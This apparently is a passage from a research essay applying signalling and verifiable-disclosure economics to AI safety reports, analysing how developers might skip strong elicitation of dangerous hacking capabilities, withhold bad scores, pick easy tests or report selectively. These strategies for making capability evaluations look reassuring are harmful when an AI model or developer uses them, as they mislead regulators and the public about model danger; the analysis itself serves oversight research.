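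The loss from exposure must also grow with the benefit of being believed safe. If that benefit were 1,000 instead of 100, the developer with the dangerous model would expect 100 − 45 − 1 = 54 from the strong pass and would run it. The loss from exposure would have to exceed 110 to deter it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar problem in asking how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that costs that merely convey information may fail, because an aggressive government might expect to gain so much later that it would accept them and wait. A company's stakes are smaller, but a developer that hopes to lead a very large market could make the same calculation.

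The figure of 99 holds only if a safe model never gets a high score. If a safe model got one 5% of the time, for instance because of contaminated test data, its developer would still expect 95 − 2.5 − 1 = 91.5, so false alarms at that rate would not deter honest developers.

It matters much more whether the developer must publish the result. If it can run the strong pass privately and publish only what it likes, a developer with a dangerous model spends 1 on the test, gains 100 one time in ten, and otherwise stays silent. Its average net gain is again 9, provided that silence is worth nothing. Readers can make silence worth nothing by treating it as a bad sign, which is the idea behind unravelling, but they may be wrong to do so.

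Someone outside the company also has to be able to discover a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to developers' non-public information, so that companies do not assess themselves. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, suggests paying whistleblowers who reveal false claims of safety, including when a laboratory misleads auditors by choosing which model to show them. Penalties after outside retesting would have a similar effect. Brundage also points out that disclosing the information needed to convince outsiders can compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. This is a real difficulty for transcripts that contain working exploits, but a poor reason to withhold a success rate and a token budget.

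### When the best types don't bother

In ordinary life the best types often don't send the signal, although Spence's model suggests they always do. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, observe that the newly rich show off their money while the old rich find this vulgar, and that mediocre students answer the teacher's easy questions while the best students are embarrassed to. They call this countersignalling. If it happens among AI developers, a missing strong pass might be a sign of confidence.

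Their simplest example is a job interview. Applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to the employer (Low, Medium or High), with as many Lows as Highs. Mediums and Highs both have good school grades and can mention them at no cost, while a Low who lied about grades would risk getting caught, at an expected cost of at least 300. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who praises every High, no Low, and half of the Mediums. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone who mentions grades is a Medium. The applicants then reason as follows:

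- A Medium gets 700 by mentioning grades. By keeping quiet, a Medium has an even chance of passing for a High or a Low, which is worth (900 + 400) ÷ 2 = 650.
- A High gets 700 by mentioning grades and 900 by keeping quiet, because the boss's recommendation will rule out any confusion with a Low.
- A Low gains nothing by lying, since the extra 300 in pay at best covers the cost.

So the Mediums mention their grades, the Highs and Lows don't, and the employer's assumption is correct. The recommendation need not be perfect. If it is wrong about a quarter of Highs and a quarter of Lows, a High who keeps quiet still expects 712.5, slightly more than 700. The result depends on the employer having information that the applicant does not control and that separates Highs from Lows much better than it separates Mediums from Lows.

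Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in eight sessions of up to 12 rounds. In each round, players received a skill level of High, Medium or Low and chose a good or a bad grade. They then learned their score on a pass-or-fail test and received a salary. In half the sessions, everyone had an even chance of passing. In the other half, Highs always passed, Lows always failed and Mediums passed half the time, so Highs could choose a bad grade without being mistaken for Lows. The experimenters made this harder to learn by paying Highs a small bonus for a good grade.

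At first, Highs chose the good grade 98% of the time in both versions. By the last three rounds, the figure was still 95% where the test was a coin toss but had fallen to 56% where it was informative. The theory predicts 100% and zero, so Highs in the informative version moved about halfway to the prediction. Mediums and Lows also chose good grades less often when the test was informative, which the theory does not predict. When Feltovich and colleagues compared whole sessions, they found no significant difference between Highs and Mediums within that version. Because a computer played the employers, the experiment shows that some people can learn to countersignal but does not show whether human employers would understand them.

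A developer with a strong safety record usually can't reasonably skip the strong pass on these grounds. Its record would have to serve the same purpose as the boss's recommendation, but a record is mostly evidence of whether the developer keeps promises, reports incidents and fixes problems, while the inability claim is about a new model. A careful company can still build a dangerous model, and is more likely to if it is also a leading company, since its models improve from one release to the next.

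The payoffs give another reason. Highs in the interview don't mention their grades because doing so would group them with the Mediums. A developer that runs the strong pass can avoid this by publishing the full curve of scores against budget, which shows how far its model falls short. In the running example that would be worth 99, so skipping the test would be worth more only if readers were already over 99% sure that the model was safe.

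A developer can skip the strongly elicited test when outside evidence already makes a hidden capability unlikely. For example, a small model is unlikely to have hidden hacking ability if it does worse on every public benchmark than its predecessors, and outsiders have already tested those predecessors with large budgets. The developer should cite this evidence, because not every reader will know of it. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's market to buyers who differ in how well informed they are, and readers of safety reports differ at least as much. A specialist may recognise that skipping the test is harmless when a legislator or a customer can't.

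In theory, countersignalling is more likely when a signal is cheap, which complicates the case for suspicion when a cheap test is omitted. If Mediums can afford to send the signal, Highs may stop sending it, and they may start again if the price rises enough to make Mediums stop. But countersignalling again requires good independent information about the sender. Without it, Highs who keep quiet look like Lows.

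### Signals about the developer's intentions

Much of the writing on costly signals in AI concerns what companies and governments intend, not what a model can do. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, take four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations and apply them to AI:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that is expensive to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate models.
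- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start whatever happens later. Large investments in testing facilities are an example.
- *Installment costs* fall due in the future, as when a developer agrees to continuing verification of its systems or to an accounting of the chips in its data centres.
- *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner include investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

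The objection about computing bills applies to sunk costs, since a test facility costs the same whether the models turn out to be safe or dangerous. A strong scaffold built for testing is closer to a reducible cost, and an even weaker sign of safety, because the developer may be able to sell a product that uses it. Tying hands is more promising. A developer could promise, before training its next model, to publish that model's score at 50 million tokens. The promise would do the developer little harm if the model is safe, but if the model is dangerous, the developer would have to publish a bad score or visibly break its word. The promise has this effect only if it names the budget and the date, because a developer can keep a promise to "test thoroughly" with almost any test.

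Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's main example of restraint by a company is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. They class the revenue Anthropic might have earned as an installment cost. Such a delay may well be informative about a company's priorities, because it is easier to bear for people who care about safety. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, depending on which ability makes it easier to acquire. Having a harmless model doesn't make the delay easier to bear, so the delay is little evidence about any particular model.

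Intentions can also change after the signal. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models treat a sender's type as fixed, but governments replace officials, and officials change their minds. The same happens in companies, so a sacrifice a company made in 2022 is fairly weak evidence about a release in 2026.

### Warnings that rivals can read

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It announced a bad result voluntarily, and in doing so told its competitors that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one.

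Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from this episode and models the dilemma. A laboratory privately learns how advanced its research is and whether its tests have turned up verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If they have, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot fake a warning. Defenders respond to a warning by fixing the weakness, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone. A rival may respond by speeding up its own research, which raises that risk and eats into the laboratory's lead. Laboratories that are further ahead lose more when this happens. The laboratory therefore publishes if

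cost of reporting < benefit of reporting − (chance that the rival speeds up × loss if it does)

In Ding's numerical example, the benefit is 4, and the loss is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other. The chance that a warning makes the rival speed up settles at about 61%. An advanced laboratory then publishes only if reporting costs less than about 2.2, while the others publish at costs up to 3.4. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, advanced laboratories, which are the most likely to have dangerous findings, publish 18% of them, while the others publish 28% of theirs.

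Silence is therefore only slightly reassuring. In the example, one project in five has evidence of danger, and laboratories publish about 21% of that evidence. For a reader who hears nothing, the probability of danger falls from 20% to about 16.5%, a likelihood ratio of 0.79. Even that small reassurance assumes, as Ding's model does, that a laboratory that has found no danger has nothing to publish. This assumption does not hold for the strong pass, because a developer whose model scored low at 50 million tokens has a result to publish, which makes its silence harder to explain.

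Competition could make the developer even less willing to run the test. If a bad result spurred on a rival and so lowered the developer's payoff by a further 20, its expected payoff from a compulsory strong pass would fall from −36 to −54. The developer would also be more tempted to hide a bad result if it could. The model would be just as dangerous even if the developer's motive were to protect a commercial lead rather than to deceive the public.

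Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings has mixed effects. When Ding raises the benefit of reporting from 4 to 7, advanced laboratories publish 33% of their dangerous findings and the others 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning. Compared with no warnings, warnings reduce the probability of an accident by 0.02 percentage points at the lower benefit but increase it by 0.08 points at the higher one. Letting laboratories also warn defenders confidentially works much better in the example. The chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, both kinds of laboratory report more often, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 points.

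Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Ding also notes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. If a laboratory's lead were too large for anyone to catch, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to announce their lead. A confidential channel also leaves ordinary readers unable to tell whether a developer ran the strong pass, because its public report would look the same whether it sent the result to a government institute or a group of defenders, or never ran the test.

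## Disclosure of checkable results and the meaning of silence

Readers who see only the score from a weakly elicited evaluation have to guess what stronger elicitation would have shown and whether the developer already knows. According to a well-known argument in economics, when sellers can withhold a result but cannot fake it, buyers should assume the worst about anything missing, and sellers who expect this will reveal nearly everything. The argument rests on several assumptions, and the most doubtful one for safety reports is that readers know the result exists.

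### Why silence should mean the worst

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more the customer buys. The salesman may leave facts out but can't misstate them, either because the customer can check them in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom showed that the customer still learns everything that matters to the purchase. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument that year in an article on warranties.

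Suppose a developer has reported a weak score close to zero, and readers think the strong pass would give 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80%, with equal probability. Higher scores mean a more dangerous model. Every developer has run the strong pass, knows its score and wants its model to look as harmless as possible. If nobody published, readers would take silence to mean the average, which is 40. That cannot last:

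- A developer with a score of 0 looks much worse than it should, so it publishes. The scores still hidden are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and silence now means 50.
- A developer with 20 would rather have readers believe 20 than 50, so it publishes too. Silence now means 60.
- A developer with 40 publishes for the same reason, and silence means 70.
- A developer with 60 publishes, which leaves only 80.

The developer with 80 neither gains nor loses by publishing, since readers already assume 80. This process is unravelling.

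Milgrom's proof reaches the same conclusion without going through the steps. No developer will let readers think its model is more dangerous than it is, because it could correct them by publishing the score. Readers therefore never overestimate how dangerous a model is. Since readers who understand the situation are right on average, they can't underestimate it either.

The argument covers vague statements as well as silence. A customer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might conclude that it does not exceed it by much, since the salesman would have said so if it did. Likewise, a reader who learns only that a model scored "below 50%" on the strong pass should assume 40 in this example, because a developer with a score of 0 or 20 would have reported it.

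A developer that cares only whether its score reaches a fixed threshold has less reason to publish than these developers, who care about every point. In the running example, a score of 20% or more triggers extra safeguards, so a developer that scored 20% or 40% gains nothing by revealing its score. If every developer at or above the threshold stays silent, readers should expect a silent developer's score to be 50% on average, rather than 80%. They can still infer that the model has reached the threshold, but they can't tell how far above it is.

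### What the argument assumes

Unravelling needs all of the following:

- *Readers know that a result exists.* In Milgrom's model the customer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- *Publishing is free.* Suppose publishing hurt the developer as much as looking 15 points more dangerous. The process above would then stop when silence meant 70, because a developer with 60 would improve its appearance by only 10 points.
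- *Nobody can fake a result.* Anyone with access to a model can repeat a run that costs $10. Outsiders can't check a score for a model that the developer has not released, or one that refuses the task when they try it.
- *Everyone wants readers to believe the same thing.* A high hacking score alarms regulators but may attract customers who want to test their own defences, so some developers could have a commercial reason to publish a bad result.
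- *Readers draw the inference.* If they treat silence as no news at all, developers with bad results can safely keep quiet.

Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable fact presented. Readers can interpret a safety report with room for only three hacking benchmarks the same way. If the scores are 2, 4 and 5%, the model probably scored 5% or higher on any other benchmark the developer ran.

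This works only if readers know how many results the developer could choose from. Suppose a developer tries five scaffolds and reports only the lowest score. If each scaffold were equally likely to produce any of the five scores in the example, independently of the others, the chance of at least one zero would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single scaffold. A reader who assumes the reported zero came from the only attempt will be far too reassured.

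### When the developer may have nothing to disclose

Readers of a safety report usually can't tell whether the developer has a strong-pass result. Ronald Dye modelled this kind of uncertainty in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the idea in 1988 for investors who are unsure what a company's managers know. In the model, as *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) describes it, a sender who has evidence must reveal all of it or none, and a sender who has no evidence cannot prove that they have none. Senders with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for senders with no news.

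Suppose that only half of developers have a strong-pass result, and that whether they have one is unrelated to how dangerous their models are. Of 100 developers, 50 have no result, and their models would have averaged 40. The other 50 have results, with ten developers at each of the five scores. If the developers with 60 and 80 keep quiet, 70 developers are silent, and their average is

(50 × 40 + 10 × 60 + 10 × 80) ÷ 70 = 3,400 ÷ 70 ≈ 48.6

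A developer with a score of 40 still publishes, because 40 looks better than the 48.6 implied by silence, but a developer with 60 now looks safer by saying nothing. Unravelling therefore stops with scores of 60 and 80 hidden, and no other arrangement is stable. For instance, if only the developers with 80 kept quiet, silence would imply a score of about 46.7, and those with 60 would stop publishing.

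A missing result is therefore bad news, but much milder than in Milgrom's case, since it raises the average from 40 to 48.6 rather than to 80. Fifty of the 70 silent developers have nothing to hide but can't prove it, so they look somewhat worse than they deserve.

A likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A model counts as dangerous here if it would score 60 or 80. All 40 developers with dangerous models are silent, and 30 of the 60 developers with safer models are silent too. Silence is therefore twice as likely from a developer with a dangerous model (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2), and it raises the probability of danger from 40% to 57%.

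Everything depends on how likely the developer is to have a result. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Scores it would withhold | Average score behind silence | Likelihood ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 and 80 | 41.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 60 and 80 | 48.6 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 60 and 80 | 56.4 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 80 only | 65.7 | 5.5 |
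| 99% | 80 only | 78.1 | 50.5 |

The absence of a strong pass from a report is near proof of a bad result if nearly all developers run one, but almost no evidence if few do. The price of the test helps readers judge which is more likely. When a run costs about $10 and needs only a higher token limit, it is reasonable to suspect that someone in the company has tried it, whereas there is no such reason to suspect an unreported laboratory trial with human participants.

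The example starts from what readers believe after seeing the weak score, so the silence is separate evidence. In the earlier example, the weak test missed 60% of dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, which gives a low score a ratio of 0.6. If silence about the strong pass has a ratio of 2, the whole report has a ratio of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it counts slightly against safety even though the only score it gives is reassuring. If silence had a ratio of 1.1 instead, the report's ratio would be 0.66, and it would still support safety.

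Rappoport proves a general version of the pattern in the table. One sender can pose as another if it could produce the other's message by leaving things out. A developer with scores at 2 million and 50 million tokens can pose as one that stopped at 2 million, but not the other way round. Readers expect more evidence when they think the senders who could pose as others are relatively more common, and Rappoport shows that this makes them respond less favourably to every message, whatever their own preferences, at least in the equilibrium that is best for readers. He compares this with the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

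A developer is therefore better off if readers believe that strong passes are rare, which gives it some reason to describe them as exotic or impractical. Published prices such as AISI's make that harder. A company's own promises also work against it. Since OpenAI's framework calls for thorough elicitation, a reader has more reason to think that OpenAI has a strong-pass result than that a company with no such policy does. Leaving the result out of OpenAI's report should therefore count for more. This seems fair, though it means that a company with a demanding policy needs to publish more to earn the same trust.

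A developer might also state that it did not run the stronger test. In Dye's model such a statement would be worthless, because a developer with a bad result could make it too. Outside the model, a false statement is riskier than an omission, since an employee or a court may later expose it. The statement is therefore somewhat better evidence than silence that the test was not run. It does not explain why the developer chose not to run a cheap test, and Dye's model does not explain this either, because it treats having a result as a matter of luck.

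### When good news looks bad

Silence need not mean bad news if publishing good news can make a sender look weak. Harbaugh and To's *False Modesty* (2018) shows how this can happen when the standard is easy to meet and readers have some information of their own.

In their example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a sender whose quality is above a standard of 0.4 can prove this for free. Each reader also has a private impression of the sender, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality. If nobody discloses, readers with a favourable impression estimate the quality at 2/3 and the others at 1/3. A silent sender of quality *q* can therefore expect an average estimate of

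*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3

This comes to about 0.47 for a sender who barely meets the standard and about 0.63 for one of quality 0.9. Suppose readers assume that anyone who discloses meeting the standard has only just met it. They then estimate a discloser's quality at 0.4, so every sender prefers to stay silent. The readers' suspicion is reasonable because the weakest senders have the least to lose by disclosing and would be the most tempted to do so.

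Readers could equally expect everyone above the standard to disclose, and then all of those senders would. Both patterns are self-sustaining. In another version, where readers' impressions are better at picking out the best senders, senders between 0.4 and about 0.87 disclose while the very best stay silent. This is countersignalling again, but here disclosure places no burden on the sender.

Restaurant hygiene grades seem to show the mixed pattern. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grade cards, from A to D. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2018) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, which is consistent with unravelling. Among those with an A, however, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues consider a mixture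 of signalling and countersignalling the best explanation.

Harbaugh and To found something similar among economists at universities in one American state. In departments with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 economists used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 in departments without them. The figures for course syllabuses were 1 of 124 and 29 of 70. This result only weakly supports the theory, because the more prestigious departments may have different customs about titles.

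The weak test sets an easy standard, so a developer that emphasizes passing it may leave experts wondering whether it has anything better. But developers publish such scores routinely, so merely including one isn't much of a boast. If the example's standard for the strong test were 0.7, even the most suspicious reader would give 0.7 to a sender who disclosed meeting it, while a silent sender could expect at most 0.67. Everyone who met the standard would therefore disclose, so fear of looking boastful is a poor explanation for omitting a good result on the strong test.

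Low expectations encourage disclosure, as a hard standard does. If readers already suspect that a new model is dangerous, almost any proof of safety improves its standing. Finer grades also help. With marks at both 0.4 and 0.6, senders above 0.6 always disclose, so readers can infer that a silent sender is below 0.6. A mark of 0.4 compares well with that group, so senders between the two marks disclose too. An exact score at a stated token budget is about as fine as a grade can be, so developers have less excuse for withholding one than for not announcing a bare "pass".

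### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Economists have tested the last assumption, that readers draw the inference, in a laboratory game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more when the guess is high. High numbers are therefore good news in this game, whereas high hacking scores are bad news. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more reveals it, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

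Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Repeated feedback helped considerably, and disclosure was nearly complete when players learned the outcome of each round and took turns in both roles.

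Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether conversation and a familiar setting also help. Their 303 participants at the University of Nottingham each played 30 rounds without feedback, and every sender faced two receivers. In one version, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating.

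Neither change significantly affected the guesses. In the plain version, senders revealed a 1 in 8% of cases, a 2 in 27%, a 3 in 63%, a 4 in 84% and a 5 in 90%. The hidden numbers averaged 1.96, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.26. Receivers were about right on how often senders revealed low numbers but underestimated how often they revealed high ones, so they were too ready to believe that a silent sender might have a high number. Only 70 of the 2,302 chat messages contained anything like the reasoning behind unravelling, although the pairs who exchanged such messages guessed lower.

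If the five numbers stood for strong-pass scores from 80% down to 0, receivers in the plain version would have taken silence to mean about 55, when the hidden scores averaged about 61. They would have made most of the correct adjustment from the midpoint of 40, and come closer to the average than a reader who assumed 80, as the theory predicts. Senders hid more than they should have. Those with a 3 hid it more than a third of the time, although they would have done better to reveal it, since receivers guessed about 2.3 when a sender was silent. Assuming the worst about silence is correct only if senders behave as the theory predicts.

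A safety report typically includes some scores and leaves out others. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, studied a simple version of this with 120 students at the University of Maryland over 50 rounds. Half the students played the usual game, and the other half played a version in which the sender had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected receivers to find a blank more suspicious when it appeared next to a revealed number.

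Senders expected this too. They revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s when they had two numbers, compared with 16.5% when they had one. Overall disclosure rose from 57.2% to 65%. In more than a third of rounds they revealed just one number, and in 87% of those cases the hidden number was lower than or equal to the revealed one. Receivers, however, became no more sceptical, and their guesses about hidden numbers rose. They treated each hidden number as unrelated to the revealed one, and often thought it might be the higher of the two.

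The table compares the hidden numbers with the guesses in both experiments. For the two-number version, it combines rounds in which the sender hid one number with rounds in which the sender hid both.

| Version of the game | Average hidden number | Average guess | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero and Sheth, plain | 1.96 | 2.26 | 0.30 |
| Montero and Sheth, with chat | 1.96 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Montero and Sheth, hygiene ratings | 1.82 | 2.19 | 0.37 |
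| Farina and Leccese, one number | 1.79 | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | 1.87 | 2.58 | 0.71 |

The version with two numbers produced the largest error, and it is the closest to a safety report that gives a weak score and leaves out a strong one. Readers of such a report have a harder task than the receivers, who knew that the sender had a second number because the screen showed a blank in its place. A safety report has no blank for a test that the developer doesn't mention, so readers have to know enough about elicitation to notice that something is missing.

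Even a minority of careful readers might be enough for unravelling if developers cared only about them. Otherwise, credulous readers give some developers a reason to stay silent. Suppose every developer has a strong-pass result, where a higher number is worse. Half of readers treat silence as uninformative and take it to mean 40, while the other half reason correctly. If developers with 60 and 80 stay silent, the careful readers take silence to mean 70, and the average across all readers is 55. A developer with 60 looks better silent than it would if it published, so unravelling can stop there. The careful readers should then assume 70 rather than 80, because credulous readers have given developers with moderately bad results a reason to hide them.

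Students guessing numbers for small sums differ from regulators and security specialists, who have more at stake and know the subject. Montero and Sheth found that receivers who did better on a short reasoning test made lower guesses, so expertise may help. Farina and Leccese cite two older experiments in which the sender might have had no information, as in Dye's model, and the results broadly matched the theory. Jin and colleagues found that receivers improved with feedback, which may matter most in practice. Readers of safety reports rarely learn what a missing result would have been, but they find out when an outside group runs the same model with a larger budget and publishes the score.

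## When nobody sees how hard the developer tested

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a developer has a test result. In practice, the developer decides how many attempts to run, with what budget and when to stop, and readers usually see little of this. Economists have studied this choice mainly for sellers and researchers seeking favourable evidence, and often find that they test more when others can't see how much they test. Whether this also holds for tests of dangerous capabilities depends on what an extra attempt can reveal.

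### Searching for good news in secret

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a biased sender who can withhold results but can't invent them. According to Herresthal's (2020) description of the model in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, the sender decides in advance how much costly research to do. The research produces many tiny signals, and the truth determines what proportion are favourable or unfavourable. The sender then chooses which signals to report.

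In a simplified version of the model, customers can't see how many tests a company ran. Running *x* tests costs the company *x*²/4 in total, and the share of favourable results equals the quality of its product, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. The company earns 1 for each percentage point of quality that customers believe the product has. Customers expect ten tests and count any missing result as unfavourable.

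- With 9 tests, the average estimate is 45 and the cost is 20.25, which leaves 24.75.
- With 10 tests, the average estimate is 50 and the cost is 25, which leaves 25.
- With 11 tests, the average estimate is at most 55 and the cost is 30.25, which leaves at most 24.75.

The company therefore runs ten tests, as customers expect. It may as well publish all the results, since customers would treat a missing one as unfavourable. If customers could see how many tests it ran, the company could run none, and they would assume average quality. It would then keep the full 50, which is 25 more than it keeps when they can't see its testing.

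The numbers are only illustrative, but Henry also finds that when research is hidden, the sender does more of it, discloses everything and is worse off. The extra research can benefit society, so compelling disclosure can do harm. In other cases Henry identifies, the sender does withhold evidence, and compelling disclosure looks more attractive.

Secrecy also affects which results readers should believe. In Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, the sender can secretly run any series of experiments. To report one result, the sender must report all the earlier ones, but can leave out any later ones.

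In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise from a dean who thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. The dean will give a small raise at 40% and a large one at 80%. If the dean could watch, the professor would choose an experiment that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight, because a pass would raise the dean's estimate to exactly 40%. This plan fails if the professor can experiment in secret, because after a pass the professor would try a harder experiment, announce a second pass and hide a failure. A dean who sees only the first pass should therefore suspect that the second experiment went badly. The professor does better with a single experiment that bad research passes only one time in sixteen, since a pass then earns the large raise and the professor has nothing to gain from another try.

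### When being watched discourages testing

Henry's sender always wants the receiver to hold a better opinion than the facts support. Herresthal considers a milder conflict. A company and a regulator would agree if they knew the truth, but when they don't, the company would accept more risk than the regulator. The company can run a limited number of free tests, one after another. Either the regulator sees every result, or the company tests in private and chooses what to show.

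Suppose the company and the regulator both start 80% sure that a product is safe. The company wants approval if the probability of safety is at least 30%, while the regulator requires 70%. There is time for three tests, each correct 70% of the time. One bad result lowers the probability to 63%, two lower it to 42%, and three to 24%.

If the regulator is watching, the company can get approval at once by not testing. Testing changes the outcome in two cases. About 9% of the time, all three results are bad and both sides favour rejection. The company gains only a little from learning this, because the probability of safety is then 24%, close to its own limit of 30%. About 8% of the time, two bad results come before a good one. The probability of safety is then 63%, so the regulator rejects a product that the company would still like to sell. The company's expected loss from the second case is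 nearly five times its expected gain from the first, so it runs no tests.

If the company tests in private, it can run all three tests, withdraw the product if every result is bad, and otherwise show the regulator one good result. The regulator can then be about 86% sure that the product is safe, and approves it. Both sides are better off than if the regulator had watched the tests, because the company withdraws the products that look worst. Herresthal proves that, under some conditions, hidden testing makes the regulator better off in every equilibrium and both sides better off in at least one.

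Many AI developers may be in a similar position. Even a developer willing to accept risks that its readers would reject may not want to release a model it believes could cause a catastrophe. If readers know that the developer tests thoroughly in private, the release is some evidence that it found nothing it considered intolerable. That should reassure readers only as far as they agree with the developer about which risks are tolerable.

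### Choosing an easy test

A developer also chooses which test to run. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) consider a seller who initially knows no more than the market and secretly picks one test from a menu. Any test may fail to produce a result, and the seller can't prove it when that happens. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller discloses the result. They pay what they expect the product to be worth.

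In equilibrium, the seller picks the test that minimizes what buyers will pay for a product with no disclosed result. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. If buyers expected a different test, they would pay more for such a product. The seller could then secretly switch tests, publish the result if it was good, and otherwise stay silent and collect the higher price.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, half of all tests produce no result, and the seller can choose any pass mark. If buyers expect a pass mark of 62, they will pay about 42.7 for a product with no disclosed result, and the seller earns 50 on average. By secretly lowering the mark to 43, the seller could earn about 50.9. The seller gains nothing by switching only when buyers expect a mark of about 41, which is also the price they then pay when no result is disclosed. But prices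 would track true values most closely at a mark of about 62. Without regulation, sellers therefore choose tests that are too easy, and a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a minimum standard.

If buyers could always see which test the seller took, testing would not raise the seller's average income, so the seller would refuse any test that cost money. In an extension where sellers already know something about their product, those with bad news still follow the minimum principle, while those with good news take harder tests to set themselves apart. A developer that skips a cheap, demanding test therefore behaves like the sellers with bad news. This comparison assumes that the developer chose its tests with readers in mind, but it might have had other reasons.

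In Shishkin's *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (2022), the sender can design any test for free, but the test produces usable evidence only with some fixed probability. The receiver accepts a project if its expected quality exceeds the value of an alternative, which only the receiver knows. When the test is unlikely to produce evidence, the sender chooses a pass-or-fail test. When evidence is more likely, the sender's test also reveals intermediate levels of quality exactly. The pass mark is higher if the receiver can't see which test the sender chose, though this difference shrinks as the probability of evidence rises. A developer that reports only "below threshold" may therefore have chosen a coarse test on purpose, even if a detailed one would have cost no more.

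More detailed evidence usually does cost more, and Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) build this into their model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*. The sender also pays a fee to have a result certified. If receivers can watch the sender gather evidence, they learn nothing, because the sender would rather save the money and receivers can see that it gathered none. If they can't watch and costs are low enough, the sender can't resist looking for good news. But the evidence it gathers shows only whether the news is good or bad, and it certifies only good news.

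Even as the cost of gathering evidence approaches zero, the evidence stays crude, and the outcome approaches the least informative one possible when evidence is free. Cheaper tokens may therefore lead developers to run more tests without reporting in more detail.

Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies how a receiver should interpret a true but imprecise statement. The sender can learn in secret for free but can prove only certain things. Suppose the chance that the truth is favourable starts at 25%, and the sender can prove only that the evidence puts it at 50% or more. The sender will gather just enough evidence to reach 50%, because weaker evidence is easier to find and supports the same statement. Receivers should therefore be as sceptical of vague statements as the customer in Milgrom's model. If a developer reports that it tested "with an extended budget", the reader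 should assume the smallest budget that fits the description.

Escudé also shows that if the sender can't prove anything better than what the receiver already believes, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender learns nothing and reports nothing. A developer whose testing effort nobody can check may be in this position.

### Showing a few results from many

Hidden effort is a particular problem when the sender can run many tests and show only the best results. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 414 students. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and some balls drawn from it, but could show the receiver only a few of the balls. Senders earned more when the receiver thought the urn was red, and receivers earned more when they judged its colour correctly. Receivers knew how many balls the sender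 could choose from.

A ball marked A came up in 45% of draws from a red urn and 10% of draws from a yellow one. In theory, a sender who can show one ball will show an A if they have one. The table gives the probability that the sender has at least one A, and how much more likely this is with a red urn than a yellow one.

| Balls to choose from | Red urn | Yellow urn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |
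| 10 | 99.7% | 65.1% | 1.5 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 1.01 |

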